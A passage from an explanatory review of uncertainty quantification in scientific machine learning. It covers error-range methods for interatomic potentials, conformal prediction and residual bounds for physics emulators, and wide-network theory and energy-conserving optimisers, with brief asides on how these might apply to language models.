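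The result is a cloud of parameter choices, one for each training point. Swinburne and Perez found that this cloud gives good limits on the errors but understates their typical size. They therefore enclose it in the smallest box whose sides lie along its principal directions, and treat every point in the box as equally likely. For each prediction, they sample parameters from the box and report the lowest and highest results.

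In the example, the box is the interval from 0 to 1, so the predictions at any x range from 0 to x. At x = 0.8 this range is 0 to 0.8, which contains the true value of 0.64. The range is wide, given that the best line predicts 0.6, an error of only 0.04. The range contains the true value for every x between 0 and 1, but at x = 2 it is 0 to 2, which doesn't contain the true value of 4.

The full box covers every training point by construction, but it may not cover a new one, so for new inputs it is an estimate of the worst case, not a proven bound. In the example, the box runs from the smallest to the largest of N randomly drawn training inputs. A new input from the same distribution falls outside with probability 2/(N + 1), or about 2% for 100 points. That calculation assumes exchangeability and does not apply to x = 2.

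### Tungsten

Swinburne and Perez first tried the method on a tungsten potential with 1,596 parameters, using DFT data deliberately made as varied as possible. The share of held-out energies and forces that fell outside the predicted ranges was 2% with far fewer training points than parameters, and 0.2% with 33 training points per parameter. The predicted average error was 23% larger than the real one, so the method did not capture these values merely by giving enormous ranges. Analyzing the full dataset took about 20 minutes on one processor core, and fitting takes about twice as long as ordinary Bayesian regression.

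Perez and colleagues then tested whether the ranges also hold for properties that engineers care about. They trained a tungsten potential on 7,000 energies and 122,853 force components, drew 500 sets of parameters from the box, and computed each property with every set. They compared the results with DFT calculations that were not in the training data. In the table, a ratio of 1 means the spread of the 500 predictions matched the size of the real error, and a lower ratio means the spread was too wide.

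| Property of tungsten | Cases | DFT value inside the range | Average ratio of actual error to standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy of other crystal structures relative to the usual one | 12 | 12 | 1.2 |
| Volume of those structures relative to the usual one | 12 | 12 | 0.5 |
| Resistance to compression (bulk modulus) | 13 | 13 | 0.9 |
| Energy of an extra atom squeezed into the crystal | 5 | 5 | 1.0 |
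| Energy of a crystal surface | 11 | 11 | 0.2 |

The ranges also enclosed the DFT results for the crystal's vibrations. The potential overestimated the high frequencies, perhaps because its training data lacked the second derivatives of the energy that determine them, and the ensemble's predictions were correspondingly broad. The best fit also overestimated the energy barrier that an atom must cross to hop into a neighbouring empty site. It was too high by about 0.5 eV, and the ensemble's spread was about right for an error of that size. At 1,000 kelvin, such an error would lower the predicted hop rate by a factor of about 330.

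Success in 53 of 53 cases is good but limited evidence. Even if the cases were independent, the calculation behind the rule of three would allow a miss rate of up to 5.5%. They are not independent, because they all use the same potential and many of the crystal structures are similar. The same 500 parameter sets missed 2.1% of energies and 3.3% of forces on single predictions.

The range from 500 draws is also much narrower than the range over the whole box. If a thousand directions contributed equally to some energy, the most extreme corners of the box would lie about 55 standard deviations from the mean, while the most extreme of 500 random draws would typically lie about three away. The worst-case range over the whole box would probably be too wide to use. The ranges from the draws are useful, but they are no longer guaranteed to cover even the training points.

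Computing a property 500 times is practical for a small crystal but not for a long simulation. Perez and colleagues tested a shortcut that runs the simulation once and uses calculus to estimate how the result would change with the parameters. It was within 4% of the full calculation for relative volumes and hopping barriers. Moracchini, Pigeon and colleagues (2026), in *Girsanov Reweighting for Uncertainty Propagation in Rare-Event Kinetics*, extend the idea to events, such as a molecule changing shape, that are so rare that even one simulation takes a lot of computation. They simulate the event with the best-fit parameters, then reweight the recorded paths by how likely each would have been under other parameters. This gives a distribution for the event's probability that reflects the uncertainty in the potential.

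### Neural networks and boxes that are too wide

The formula for the cloud requires a model that is linear in its features, but many current potentials are neural networks. MACE, a widely used family of them, treats atoms as nodes in a graph and passes information between neighbours through several layers. A final step, the readout, turns the resulting numbers into energies, and its last operation is a weighted sum. Researchers can therefore freeze everything before the weighted sum and treat its output as a fixed list of features.

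Perez and colleagues used this on MACE-MPA-0, a model trained on materials from across the periodic table. They used half of a database covering 89 elements to fit a linear correction to the model's energies, with 256 features per atom. About 1% of the energies in the other half fell outside the resulting ranges.

Moracchini and colleagues suggest that looking only at the readout may give a conservative upper limit on the uncertainty. Their intuition, which they do not prove, is that a model with fewer adjustable parameters fits the data less well, so its misfit should be larger than the full network's.

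Simmons and colleagues tested a small MACE model of aluminium and found the ensemble "overly conservative". Its predictions of the crystal's stiffness varied widely, although the network was flexible enough to match the measured values. They narrowed the spread with knowledge from outside the training data, requiring every member of the ensemble to match the measured elastic constants to within 1%. The predicted barriers to defect movement hardly changed, which suggests that the requirement did not distort the rest of the model.

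Another problem with the box, besides its width, is that it may contain parameters that describe impossible materials. In a simpler aluminium potential with 91 parameters, some members of the ensemble predicted vibrations with imaginary frequencies, so the crystal would be unstable. Simmons and colleagues required every point in the cloud to give a stable crystal and then sampled from the box around the cloud. Because the box also contains parameters far from any point in the cloud, only 7.2% of 418 samples gave stable crystals, and they discarded the rest. For a potential with 684 parameters, 95% of 21 samples gave stable crystals.

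The same kind of constraint improved the best fit itself. In a simulation at 200 kelvin, the original 91-parameter potential lost the crystal structure of aluminium, and atoms had on average 9.5 nearest neighbours instead of 12. With stability imposed over a range of volumes, the average was 12.0. The constraint uses physical knowledge in place of data, though Simmons and colleagues do not claim that the potential is accurate.

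### A harder test on silicon

In *Jackknife-conformal uncertainty for linear ACE potentials* (2026), Kermode, who also co-wrote the aluminium study, compares the method with one of his own on silicon. His method leaves out one training configuration at a time, records how much the fit changes, and scales the resulting spread to match errors on held-out data. The scaling step borrows from conformal prediction, which uses past errors to construct intervals with a chosen coverage.

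Kermode converted the box into regions that should contain 90% of the true forces. On test atoms, they contained 95% of the forces for a small potential with 223 parameters and 84% for a large one with 5,476. He then refitted both potentials without any cracks or screw dislocations (line defects around which the crystal planes form a spiral) and tested them on those structures. Coverage was 89% for the small potential but 59% for the large one, and on one type of crack it fell to 40%. The spread can therefore become far too narrow on structures missing from the training data, even when the potential itself is more accurate. Because these are 90% regions, the results don't show how often a full range from lowest to highest would have failed to contain the true force.

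The rival method covered 76% of the same forces for the small potential and 91% for the large one, so neither method was reliable for both. For 20 material properties, 95% intervals should contain about 19 of the values. The box method's intervals contained 15 for the small potential and 17 for the large one, while the rival method's contained 17 and 15, respectively.

Some of the rival method's misses have a clear cause. Both potentials underestimated the energy of an extra atom in the crystal, the large one by up to 0.6 eV, and the intervals missed the true value for all three positions tested. Every training example of such a defect came from a hot simulation in which the atoms were moving, but the tested property is for atoms at rest. Leaving out one hot snapshot barely changes the fit because all the others share the same bias.

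Kermode also found that a box drawn around all the training points was unphysical for silicon. The correction for a point divides by its leverage, so a point with almost no leverage can require an enormous change in the parameters. The standard software avoids this by using only the half of the points with the highest leverage, but the covering rule then no longer holds for the other half.

### Conditions, and what a language model would need

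Swinburne and Perez designed the method for misspecified models with nearly noise-free data and far more data points than parameters. Their exact formula also requires a model that is linear in its features. Noise is harmful because the method has to fit every point exactly. If the value of y at x = 0.01 were off by 0.1, the slope through that point would be off by 10, and the box would widen to include that slope.

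They also assume that nobody uses the model far outside its training data, and they recommend checking this with a measure such as leverage. In the x² example, the leverage is at most 3 on the training inputs and 12 at x = 2, where the range fails, so the check would flag that input but would not measure the size of the error.

A language model meets only some of these conditions. It is very likely misspecified, and developers often train on many more tokens than the model has parameters. But text is far from noise-free. Many different words can follow "The weather today is", and a model that assigned all its probability to the one in the training text would be wrong about the others. The pointwise sets also don't exist in the usual setup, because no choice of parameters reproduces an observed token exactly. The model computes a score for each possible next token and converts the scores to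 probabilities with a formula that never gives exactly 1 for finite scores.

A language model is not linear in its parameters either, and Swinburne and Perez leave non-linear models to future work. Its last layer usually is linear, as in MACE, so one could freeze the earlier layers and apply the method to the last layer alone. With 4,000 features and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that layer has 400 million weights. The computation needed to find the box's directions grows with the cube of the number of parameters, so it would be about 10¹⁶ times as much as for the tungsten potential.

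A narrower target could meet the conditions. Suppose a fixed program scores how harmful each answer is, and the language model always gives its single most likely answer. The score is then a deterministic function of the prompt. A linear fit from 4,000 internal features to this score has 4,000 parameters, fewer than Kermode's large silicon potential has, and a few hundred thousand scored answers would be enough data. The box would give a range for the score of a new prompt before the model answers it.

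Such a range would be most trustworthy for prompts like those already judged, but attackers look for prompts unlike those. Leverage would flag an unusual prompt only if its internal features were also unusual. Kermode observes a similar problem in silicon, where atoms beside a crack or at the core of a dislocation can have features much like those of atoms in an undamaged crystal, even though the potential's errors on them are larger.

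## Prediction intervals for learned physics emulators

A machine-learned potential speeds up each step of a simulation, while an emulator replaces the whole simulation. Engineers run the simulation a few hundred times with different inputs, train a network on the results, and then use the network for new inputs because it runs far faster. Physics-informed neural networks are emulators that can learn without simulation runs, by minimising violations of the differential equation that governs the system.

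Neither kind of network comes with error bars. Researchers usually add them as a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the true output with a stated probability such as 95%.

### Intervals from many candidate functions

*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) reviews the main methods. Several of them measure how much predictions differ among many functions that could explain the training data.

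A Gaussian process starts from a prior over functions. The user chooses a kernel, a formula for how strongly the outputs at two inputs are correlated, and the correlation usually falls with distance. Given the training data, the output at a new input has a bell-curve distribution, and linear algebra gives its mean and variance. The 95% interval is the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations. Suppose the prior standard deviation is 1, the correlation at distance d is exp(−d²/2), and there is one exact data point. The standard deviation at distance d from that point is √(1 − exp(−d²)), which is 0.1 at d = 0.1 and almost 1 at d = 3. Far from the data, the interval is the prior's 95% interval, so its width depends entirely on the kernel. Some neural networks become Gaussian processes as their layers become infinitely wide.

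A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. The user draws many sets of weights from this distribution, called the posterior, and computes a prediction with each. Suppose three draws predict 9, 10 and 11 degrees, and each also estimates that the data scatter around its prediction with a standard deviation of 1. The variance of the three predictions, 0.67, is the epistemic part, and the variance of the scatter, 1, is the aleatoric part. The total is 1.67, so the 95% interval is 10 ± 2.5 degrees. Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a large network. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which explores the possible weights like a particle moving over a landscape, approaches it given enough computation. Variational inference takes less computation because it fits a simple distribution, often a bell curve around one good set of weights,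 but it can miss other sets that fit the data equally well.

Engineers build an ensemble by training perhaps ten networks on the same data from different random starting weights, which takes about ten times the computation of training one. They use the spread of the predictions to estimate epistemic uncertainty. If the networks all learn nearly the same function, the spread is too small, so repulsive ensembles add a training term that makes the networks differ more. Particle physicists studying the proton's interior instead train each network on a different resampled copy of the data, so the spread also reflects how much the result depends on the particular measurements.

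These intervals can be too narrow when all the candidates share an error, as happened with the Bayesian posterior for interatomic potentials.

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction measures the network's errors on data it was not trained on, and needs no assumption about why the errors occur. The most common version, split conformal prediction, works as follows:

1. Set aside n cases as a calibration set and train the network on the rest.
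2. Record the size of the network's error on each calibration case.
3. Choose a coverage 1 − α and sort the n errors from smallest to largest. Let q be the error in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For each new input, report the network's prediction plus or minus q.

If the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, this interval contains the true value with probability at least 1 − α. If no two errors can be equal, the probability is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so the intervals are not much wider than necessary.

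With 99 calibration cases and 90% coverage, q is the 90th smallest error, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Suppose q is 3 degrees. If the emulator predicts 450 degrees for a new input, the interval runs from 447 to 453 degrees.

To prove this, we rank the unknown error on the new case together with the 99 known errors. Because the 100 cases are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. It is no larger than q exactly when it is among the 90 smallest, which has probability 90/100. Ties can only raise this probability.

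The proof doesn't depend on the network's accuracy. A poor network has a large q and therefore wide intervals, but the coverage is still right. In *Beyond 5σ*, a talk to particle physicists, Araz (2026) showed a toy problem in which a Gaussian process's intervals contained 80.6% of the points, while conformal intervals around an overfitted model contained 97.6%.

High coverage requires a lot of calibration data. With 99 calibration cases, the highest coverage this method can guarantee is 99%. A higher guarantee would require an error ranked above the largest one observed, so the only valid interval would be infinitely wide. To guarantee at most one miss in a million, engineers would need 999,999 calibration cases.

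### Coverage is an average

As with the wing intervals earlier, the guarantee applies to coverage averaged over cases, which statisticians call "marginal" coverage. If 10% of an emulator's inputs produce turbulent flows, intervals with 90% coverage could miss the true value for every one of them. Araz labelled a plot of coverage against the momentum of particle jets with the warning "Coverage is only marginal!" Haußmann and colleagues note that no method can guarantee the stated coverage at every individual input without assumptions about the distribution.

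Engineers can reduce the problem by dividing each calibration error by the network's own uncertainty estimate for that case. They find q for these ratios, then multiply it by the estimate for the new input. If the estimate is 1 degree for smooth flows and 5 degrees for turbulent ones, the turbulent intervals are five times as wide. The guarantee still holds only on average, but if the estimates are good, the misses are spread more evenly.

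The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. By chance, a set may contain unusually small errors and give a q that is too small. With 99 calibration cases, about 6% of sets would give intervals with true coverage below 85%.

Yu, Ho and Wang (2025), in *A Conformal Prediction Framework for Uncertainty Quantification in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, used this scaled version to correct intervals from other methods so that they would contain about 95% of test values. One of these methods was dropout, which switches off random parts of a network to get varied predictions. On the Allen–Cahn equation, which describes how materials separate into phases, the dropout intervals contained 42% of the test values before calibration and 97% afterwards. On a three-dimensional wave problem, intervals based on distances between the network's internal features went from containing 12% to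 92%. The 92% is below the target, but chance can easily produce a three-point shortfall with 200 calibration cases and 200 test cases. The test inputs came from the same distribution as the calibration inputs, so these experiments did not test extrapolation.

### Outside the training data

Haußmann and colleagues tested how four methods extrapolate by fitting a curve with training data from only part of its range. The methods were a Gaussian process, a network with conformal intervals, a Bayesian network fitted by variational inference and a repulsive ensemble. Their intervals were similar inside the training range, where actual coverage was close to the stated coverage, but visibly different outside it. When the test included points from outside the range, actual coverage did not match the stated coverage for any of the methods.

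Outside the range, the data no longer determine the curve, so each interval reflects its method's assumptions, which are the kernel chosen for the Gaussian process and the architecture and training for the networks. Basic conformal intervals stay the same width however far the input is from the calibration data. If q is 3 degrees, the interval is always the prediction plus or minus 3 degrees. The coverage proof doesn't apply outside the range, because cases there are not exchangeable with cases inside it.

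Even the cause of the uncertainty can be hard to identify. In another experiment, Haußmann and colleagues removed a square from the middle of a classifier's training data. The Bayesian network was uncertain about inputs in the square, but its calculation misclassified this uncertainty as noise, when the cause was missing data. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which requires more computation, separated the two causes much better. A developer who relied on the first calculation might decide that collecting more data in the square would not help.

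In an earlier paper, *Using Uncertainty Quantification to Characterize and Improve Out-of-Domain Learning for PDEs*, Mouli, Maddix and colleagues (2024) were more optimistic about ensembles. They trained Fourier neural operators, a type of network that maps the parameters of a differential equation to its solution, on 400 examples for each of three equations. The equations describe heat flow, flow through a porous material, and a problem with a sharp moving front. For heat flow, the input was the diffusivity, which sets how quickly heat spreads. Training values lay between 1 and 5, and the hardest test used values between 7 and 8.

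In that test, the range from an ensemble of ten networks contained the true solution. The other methods, including a Bayesian network and dropout, gave narrow ranges that missed it. Mouli and colleagues scored how closely the stated uncertainty tracked the actual error. A score of 0 is best, and a score near 1 means the two are unrelated. For heat flow, the ensemble scored 0.05 and the other methods about 0.8.

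The ten networks had very different weights. Training made their predictions agree for diffusivities between 1 and 5, but they could still differ at 7 or 8. Mouli and colleagues also built a version that needs less compute, a single network with several output layers trained to differ from one another. Its scores were 2 to 70 times better than those of the other low-compute methods.

However, the score does not measure coverage, which is how often a 95% interval, for example, contains the true value. It rescales the uncertainties before comparing them with the errors, so intervals ten times too narrow would score as well as correct ones. In these results, the ensemble's spread was still a good guide to where the errors were large, and engineers could use it to decide which inputs to simulate in full. In the 2026 review's test, the repulsive ensemble, like the other methods, lost its calibration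 outside the training range. Kermode's intervals for silicon also became too narrow on cracks and dislocations that were missing from the training data.

### What the governing equation adds

If engineers know the equation an emulator is meant to solve, they can check its output without knowing the true solution. They substitute the output into the equation and compute the residual, the amount by which the two sides differ. They can do this at any input, including one far from the training data.

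For some equations, the residual also bounds the error. Flores, Graf and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Uncertainty Quantification in Physics-Informed Neural Networks Using Error Bounds*, prove the simplest case. Suppose the true solution u satisfies du/dt = f(t), and the emulator's solution û starts from the same value at t = 0. The residual is R(t) = dû/dt − f(t), the difference between the two rates of change. Adding up this difference over time gives the error:

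û(T) − u(T) = ∫ R(t) dt, from 0 to T.

If the residual never exceeds ε in size between 0 and T, the error at T is therefore at most εT.

For example, let a particle start at position 0 and move with velocity cos t, so its true position is sin t. Suppose an emulator predicts the position t − t³/6. The residual is 1 − t²/2 − cos t, and its size grows steadily with t. Up to t = 1 it is at most 0.040, so the error at t = 1 is at most 0.040. The actual error is 0.008. Up to t = 3 the residual reaches 2.51, so the bound is 7.5, while the actual error is 1.6. The bound is loose, but its size at t = 3 is a clear sign that the emulator may be badly wrong there. Computing the bound requires only the emulator and the known velocity.

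A small residual at one moment does not guarantee a small error then, so the check has to cover the whole path from the starting point. If the emulator's velocity is 0.1 too high for the first second and exactly right afterwards, the residual falls to zero but the position stays 0.1 too high. Flores and colleagues saw this in a network trained on a cosmological equation, where among points with the same residual, some had errors close to the largest and others close to the smallest.

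Whether errors grow or shrink over time depends on the equation. For du/dt + u = f(t), old errors die away, and the bound is ε(1 − e^(−T)), which never exceeds ε. Errors grow for du/dt − u = f(t), where the bound is ε(e^T − 1), or about 22,000ε at T = 10. One equation that Flores and colleagues studied gives the density of matter in the universe as a function of redshift z, a measure of how much the universe has expanded since light set out. Their error bound is ε((1 + z)³ − (1 + z))/2, which is 3ε at z = 1 and 30ε at z = 3.

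Such a bound limits the emulator's distance from the equation's solution, so it applies to the physical system only if the equation describes that system correctly. The emulator must also start from the right value, which Flores and colleagues build into the network's formula. ε must be the true maximum of the residual, but they compute it on a grid and could miss a spike between grid points, just as a search for McDiarmid diameters can miss the largest change.

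Researchers have derived bounds of this kind for linear ordinary differential equations and for some non-linear and partial ones. Yu and colleagues doubt that residuals give useful error bounds for partial differential equations in general, because existing theorems need restrictive assumptions. This is partly why they use conformal prediction instead.

Flores and colleagues tested whether the bounds improve uncertainty estimates outside the training region. They trained an ordinary network on the equation and computed its error bound. They then trained Bayesian networks to copy the ordinary network, using the bound as the standard deviation of the copying error. The table gives the average gap between stated and actual coverage for two cosmological models, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 0.5.

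| Cosmological model | Bayesian method | Without error bounds | With error bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model (ΛCDM) | Bayesian last layer only | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Standard model (ΛCDM) | Variational inference | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Standard model (ΛCDM) | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Changing dark energy (CPL) | Variational inference | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Changing dark energy (CPL) | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.07 | 0.19 |

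The bounds helped in four of the five cases. They did not help in the fifth, probably because the original network stayed close to the true solution, which made its error bound narrow, while the Bayesian copy drifted away. The bound applies only to the network whose residual was used to compute it, so it is only an estimate when used as a standard deviation for another network.

Checking only part of the physics is much weaker than checking the full equation. Mouli and colleagues corrected their emulators' predictions to obey a conservation law, for example by having the right total amount of heat, with the largest corrections where the stated uncertainty was highest. This reduced the error of the low-compute ensemble by up to 34%, but for a method with misleading uncertainties it raised the error by 1,300% in one test. For large shifts on the two harder equations, errors remained high even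 though the predictions obeyed the law exactly. Many wrong solutions have the right total, whereas the full equation with its starting value has only one solution in the cases where these bounds apply.

### What could replace the equation for a language model

A similar bound for a language model would need a check that works on any prompt without access to the right answer, and a theorem that a small violation of the check implies a small error. Some tasks have both. If a model is asked to factorise a number, anyone can check the proposed factors by multiplying them. If it writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a proof checker can verify every step, no matter how much the theorem differs from the training data. A proof that passes is certain to prove the statement as written, though the user may have meant a different one. Tests of a computer program give a weaker guarantee, since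 a program can pass them all and still fail on another input.

For ordinary questions, the available checks resemble a conservation law. Suppose a model gives a statement a probability of 0.7 and its negation a probability of 0.6. The correct probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of the answers is off by at least 0.15. But a model that answers 0.9 and 0.1 passes the check even if the statement is false. Consistency checks therefore miss many wrong answers, and nobody has an equation that determines whether an answer is harmful.

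Conformal prediction does not need such an equation, so it applies directly to multiple-choice questions. The error on a calibration question is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the correct option. If the 90th smallest of 99 such errors is 0.8, the developer reports every option to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.2. For a new question exchangeable with the calibration questions, the reported set contains the correct option with probability at least 90%. If the model is unsure, the set may be large and uninformative.

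A longer answer has too many alternatives to list, but a developer can use the same argument to filter its claims. Suppose the model attaches a confidence to each claim, and people mark the claims in 99 calibration answers as true or false. For each answer, the developer records the confidence of the most confident false claim, or zero if there is none, and takes the 90th smallest of these numbers as a threshold. In a new answer, the developer deletes every claim whose confidence is at or below the threshold. With probability at least 90%, the same people would mark all the remaining claims as true.

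If false claims often come with high confidence, the threshold will be high and the filter may delete most of the answer. The 90% guarantee is again an average over prompts, so the filter could fail on nearly every medical question if such questions are rare. The guarantee also requires new prompts to be exchangeable with the calibration prompts, which is not true of prompts that an attacker designs to produce confident falsehoods.

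## Predictions from the statistical physics of neural networks

Conformal intervals are computed from a network's errors on past cases. Physicists often estimate the error from the theory instead. They write the answer as a series in a small quantity, keep the first few terms and estimate the error from dropping the rest, called the truncation error.

For a pendulum that swings θ radians to either side, the exact period is

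T = 2π√(L/g) × (1 + θ²/16 + 11θ⁴/3072 + …).

The usual formula keeps only the 1. For a swing of 11.5 degrees, θ is 0.2 radians and the first neglected term is 0.25%, which is where that figure in the pendulum's error budget came from. The next term is only 0.0006%.

Physicists usually estimate the truncation error by the size of the first neglected term. For a pendulum released at 90 degrees, keeping the θ²/16 term gives a period 15.4% longer than the small-angle formula does. The next term is 2.2%, but the actual error is 2.6%. The first neglected term is a good estimate of the error but not an upper bound, because every term in this series is positive and the estimate is therefore always too small.

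If nobody has computed the next term, physicists often estimate it by raising the small quantity to the next power and assuming a coefficient of about 1. For the pendulum, this would overstate the θ⁴ term by a factor of 279. Such estimates can just as easily be too low.

### Networks of infinite width

The small quantity for a neural network is one over its width, the number of units in a layer. Halverson (2025), in *Oxford Lectures on Physics for AI*, starts with a network that has a single hidden layer of N units and has not yet been trained:

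φ(x) = (w₁h₁(x) + w₂h₂(x) + … + w_N h_N(x)) / √N

Here hᵢ(x) is the output of unit i and wᵢ is its weight. Engineers draw the initial weights independently at random, so φ(x) is a sum of N independent terms with the same distribution. By the central limit theorem, the distribution of φ(x) approaches a Gaussian, or bell curve, as N grows. The outputs at several inputs likewise approach a joint Gaussian distribution, so an infinitely wide random network is a Gaussian process, like those used to compute intervals for emulators. The probabilities describe variation across networks with different random weights.

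At finite width the distribution is not quite a bell curve. One measure of the difference is the excess kurtosis, which is zero for a bell curve and positive when extreme values are more common. Halverson's formula for the first correction gives, for a single input,

excess kurtosis = (1/N) × [(⟨w⁴⟩/⟨w²⟩²) × (⟨h⁴⟩/⟨h²⟩²) − 3],

where the angle brackets are averages over the random weights. If the weights follow a bell curve, the first ratio is 3. For ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise, the second ratio is 6. The excess kurtosis is therefore 15/N, or 0.15 for 100 units and 0.015 for 1,000.

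The table shows how well the first correction predicts extreme outputs for a network with 100 ReLU units.

| Distance of the output from its mean | Probability at infinite width | With the 1/N correction | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 3 standard deviations | 0.27% | 0.37% | 0.37% |
| More than 6 standard deviations | 1 in 507 million | 1 in 59 million | About 1 in 10 million |

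At three standard deviations, the correction removes almost all of the error. At six standard deviations, the correction is nearly eight times as large as the term it corrects, a clear sign that the series is unreliable there, and the corrected probability is still too low by a factor of about six. An expansion that works well for typical outputs can therefore fail for the rare outputs that matter most for safety.

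### Depth divided by width

Each layer of a random network multiplies the signal's strength by a slightly random factor, and these factors compound. For a plain network with L hidden layers of N ReLU units each, the excess kurtosis of the output is exactly 3[(1 + 5/N)^L − 1]. To first order in 1/N this is 15L/N, so the output is close to Gaussian only when depth divided by width is small.

*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) reaches the same conclusion for deep networks more generally. When L/N is zero, the units don't interact, and the network is not deep in any useful sense. When L/N is small but not zero, a theory that stops at the first correction accurately describes the trained network's output. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, let the theory describe deeper networks.

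The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 12 layers and a width of 768. For a plain ReLU network of that shape, the first term gives an excess kurtosis of 0.234, and the exact value is 0.243. For a network with 100 layers of 100 units, the first term gives 15, and the exact value is 391.

GPT-2, however, is not a plain ReLU network. Halverson notes that for attention, which language models use to combine information from different tokens, the number of attention heads working in parallel has to be large. The smallest GPT-2 has only 12 heads per layer, and 1/12 is not very small.

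For a hackathon, PIBBSS (now Principles of Intelligence) asked when a linear or Gaussian approximation of a network can be trusted. The ratio of the network's depth to its width partly answers this question, but a full answer would also have to cover what training does to the network.

### What a proven limit costs

For the random network with one hidden layer, the Berry–Esseen theorem gives a limit on the error, because it bounds how far the distribution of a sum of independent terms can be from a bell curve. For 100 ReLU units, it guarantees that the probability of exceeding any given value is within 17 percentage points of the bell curve's. The largest actual difference is about 0.3 percentage points. The network would need about 3 trillion units for the theorem to guarantee a difference below one in a million.

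The expansion is far more accurate than this but comes with no guarantee. The comparisons above were possible only because random ReLU networks are simple enough to solve by other means. For a trained language model, nobody has an exact answer to check the expansion against, and the size of the neglected terms has to be judged.

### Training with frozen features

Training is also simpler at infinite width. With so many weights, each has to move only slightly to fit the data, so the output is nearly a linear function of the changes in the weights. A fixed function Θ(x, x′), the neural tangent kernel, then determines how much training on input x′ changes the output at x. Halverson derives the final prediction exactly for training that minimises squared error. With one training example x₁ whose correct output is y₁, the prediction at x, averaged over initial weights, is

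y₁ × Θ(x, x₁) / Θ(x₁, x₁).

If y₁ is 10 and Θ(x, x₁) is half of Θ(x₁, x₁), the network predicts 5. With more examples, the prediction is a weighted sum of all the correct outputs, and the kernel determines the weights.

This result gives the average prediction of infinitely many networks, each infinitely wide and trained for an infinite time. But Halverson objects that the kernel never changes, so the network only interpolates between training examples with a function that was fixed before training. It learns no features, the internal quantities a real network develops to describe its inputs, such as the presence of an edge in an image. Theorists can change how the weights and learning rates scale with width so that very wide networks still learn features, but they then lose the simple formula with a fixed kernel.

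### Whether the theory ignores the data

Some AI safety researchers find the physics approach promising because a system with very many parts can still be predictable. An engine may contain 10²³ gas molecules, and engineers control it without tracking any of them. Others reply that no single molecule matters in a gas, whereas a few weights in a language model can have a disproportionate effect on its behaviour.

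Critics also object that most results about very wide networks don't depend on the data. Shuffling the labels in a training set, so that photographs of cats get random labels, doesn't change the neural tangent kernel, and the infinitely wide network fits the shuffled labels as perfectly as the real ones. The network's predictions still depend on the labels, but nothing in the theory distinguishes meaningful labels from random ones. The theory therefore cannot explain behaviour that arises only because the data are meaningful, such as following an instruction or deceiving a user.

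Defenders accept this for most work on fixed kernels but point out that mean-field theories do depend on the data. In these theories, each unit responds to the average effect of all the others, and the equations include the distribution of the data. Some versions also apply to finite networks. Critics answer that the data usually enter the equations only through coarse summaries, such as averages and variances, and that the equations don't help us understand what the data contain.

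Both sides could be right, because if a separate theory explained the structure of data, the existing theory might be able to apply that explanation to networks. Until someone has a theory of the structure of data, physics-style results are more likely to predict how training behaves, such as which initial weights keep it stable, than how often a chatbot gives a harmful answer.

### An optimiser with predictable outcomes

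De Luca and Silverstein (2022), in *Born-Infeld (BI) for AI*, designed a new training method whose outcomes should follow a known distribution. Training uses an optimiser, a rule that changes the parameters step by step to reduce the loss, which measures the error on the training data. Standard optimisers behave like a ball rolling downhill with friction. The ball may stop in a high valley, where the loss is still large, and no general formula gives the probability that it ends in a given valley.

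De Luca and Silverstein's method, Energy Conserving Descent (ECD), has no friction. The ball keeps its energy but slows down as the loss approaches its lowest value. In the version by De Luca, Gatti and Silverstein (2023), in *Improving Energy Conserving Descent for Machine Learning*, the ball's mass grows as the loss falls, and its speed obeys

speed² = E × (F − F₀)^η,

where E is the energy, F the loss, F₀ a guess at the lowest possible loss, and η a number of at least 1 that the user chooses. Because the speed is zero only when F reaches F₀, the ball cannot get stuck in a high valley. *Classical and Quantum Speedups for Non-Convex Optimization via Energy Conserving Descent* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary gradient methods, which slow down because they lose energy.

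The predicted distribution comes from a standard result in mechanics. If a system's motion is chaotic enough to mix thoroughly, the time it spends in a region is proportional to the region's volume, counting possible momenta as well as positions. In ECD the momentum is larger where the loss is lower, so low-loss regions have more of this volume. For n parameters, the probability density is proportional to

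(F − F₀)^(−ηn/2).

With η = 1 and two parameters, halving F − F₀ doubles the density. With 100 parameters, the same halving multiplies the density by 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, although regions with lower loss take up a much smaller share of the parameter space.

De Luca and Silverstein tested the original version on a function of two parameters with two equally deep valleys, one with sides that curve about half as steeply as the other's. The theory predicts that the wider valley will attract 1.93 times as many runs as the narrower one, or 66% of the total. In 1,000 runs, the ratio was within about 11% of the prediction, which puts the wider valley's share between 63% and 68%. Chance alone could easily explain the difference.

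The match depended on mixing, and even in this simple landscape the motion did not mix without the random changes of direction that De Luca and Silverstein added to the algorithm. They say that the method has no general theoretical guarantee and that finding the mixing time usually requires experiments. They illustrate the danger with a particle in a box that has a tiny hole. Almost all the volume it can reach lies outside the box, but it may take arbitrarily long to get out.

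De Luca and colleagues found that the 2023 version matched or beat standard optimisers on small and medium-sized problems. It did worse on transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training*, trace the problem to a symmetry. An attention head compares tokens by taking dot products of two sets of vectors, called queries and keys. Rotating both sets together leaves every dot product unchanged. In mechanics, a rotational symmetry implies a conserved angular momentum. Here the conserved angular momentum diverts energy into rotations that do not reduce the loss and suppresses the mixing on which the predicted distribution depends. In a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, these symmetries account for only about 0.5% of the directions in which the parameters can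 move.

Silverstein and colleagues broke the symmetry by adding random vectors that training does not adjust, which gives each head a preferred direction. ECD then became competitive with SOAP, a strong optimiser that uses more memory, on loss and logical reasoning. But good performance doesn't show that the outcomes follow the predicted distribution. Checking that would take many training runs and knowledge of the valleys' shapes, and De Luca and Silverstein acknowledge that this knowledge is often unavailable.

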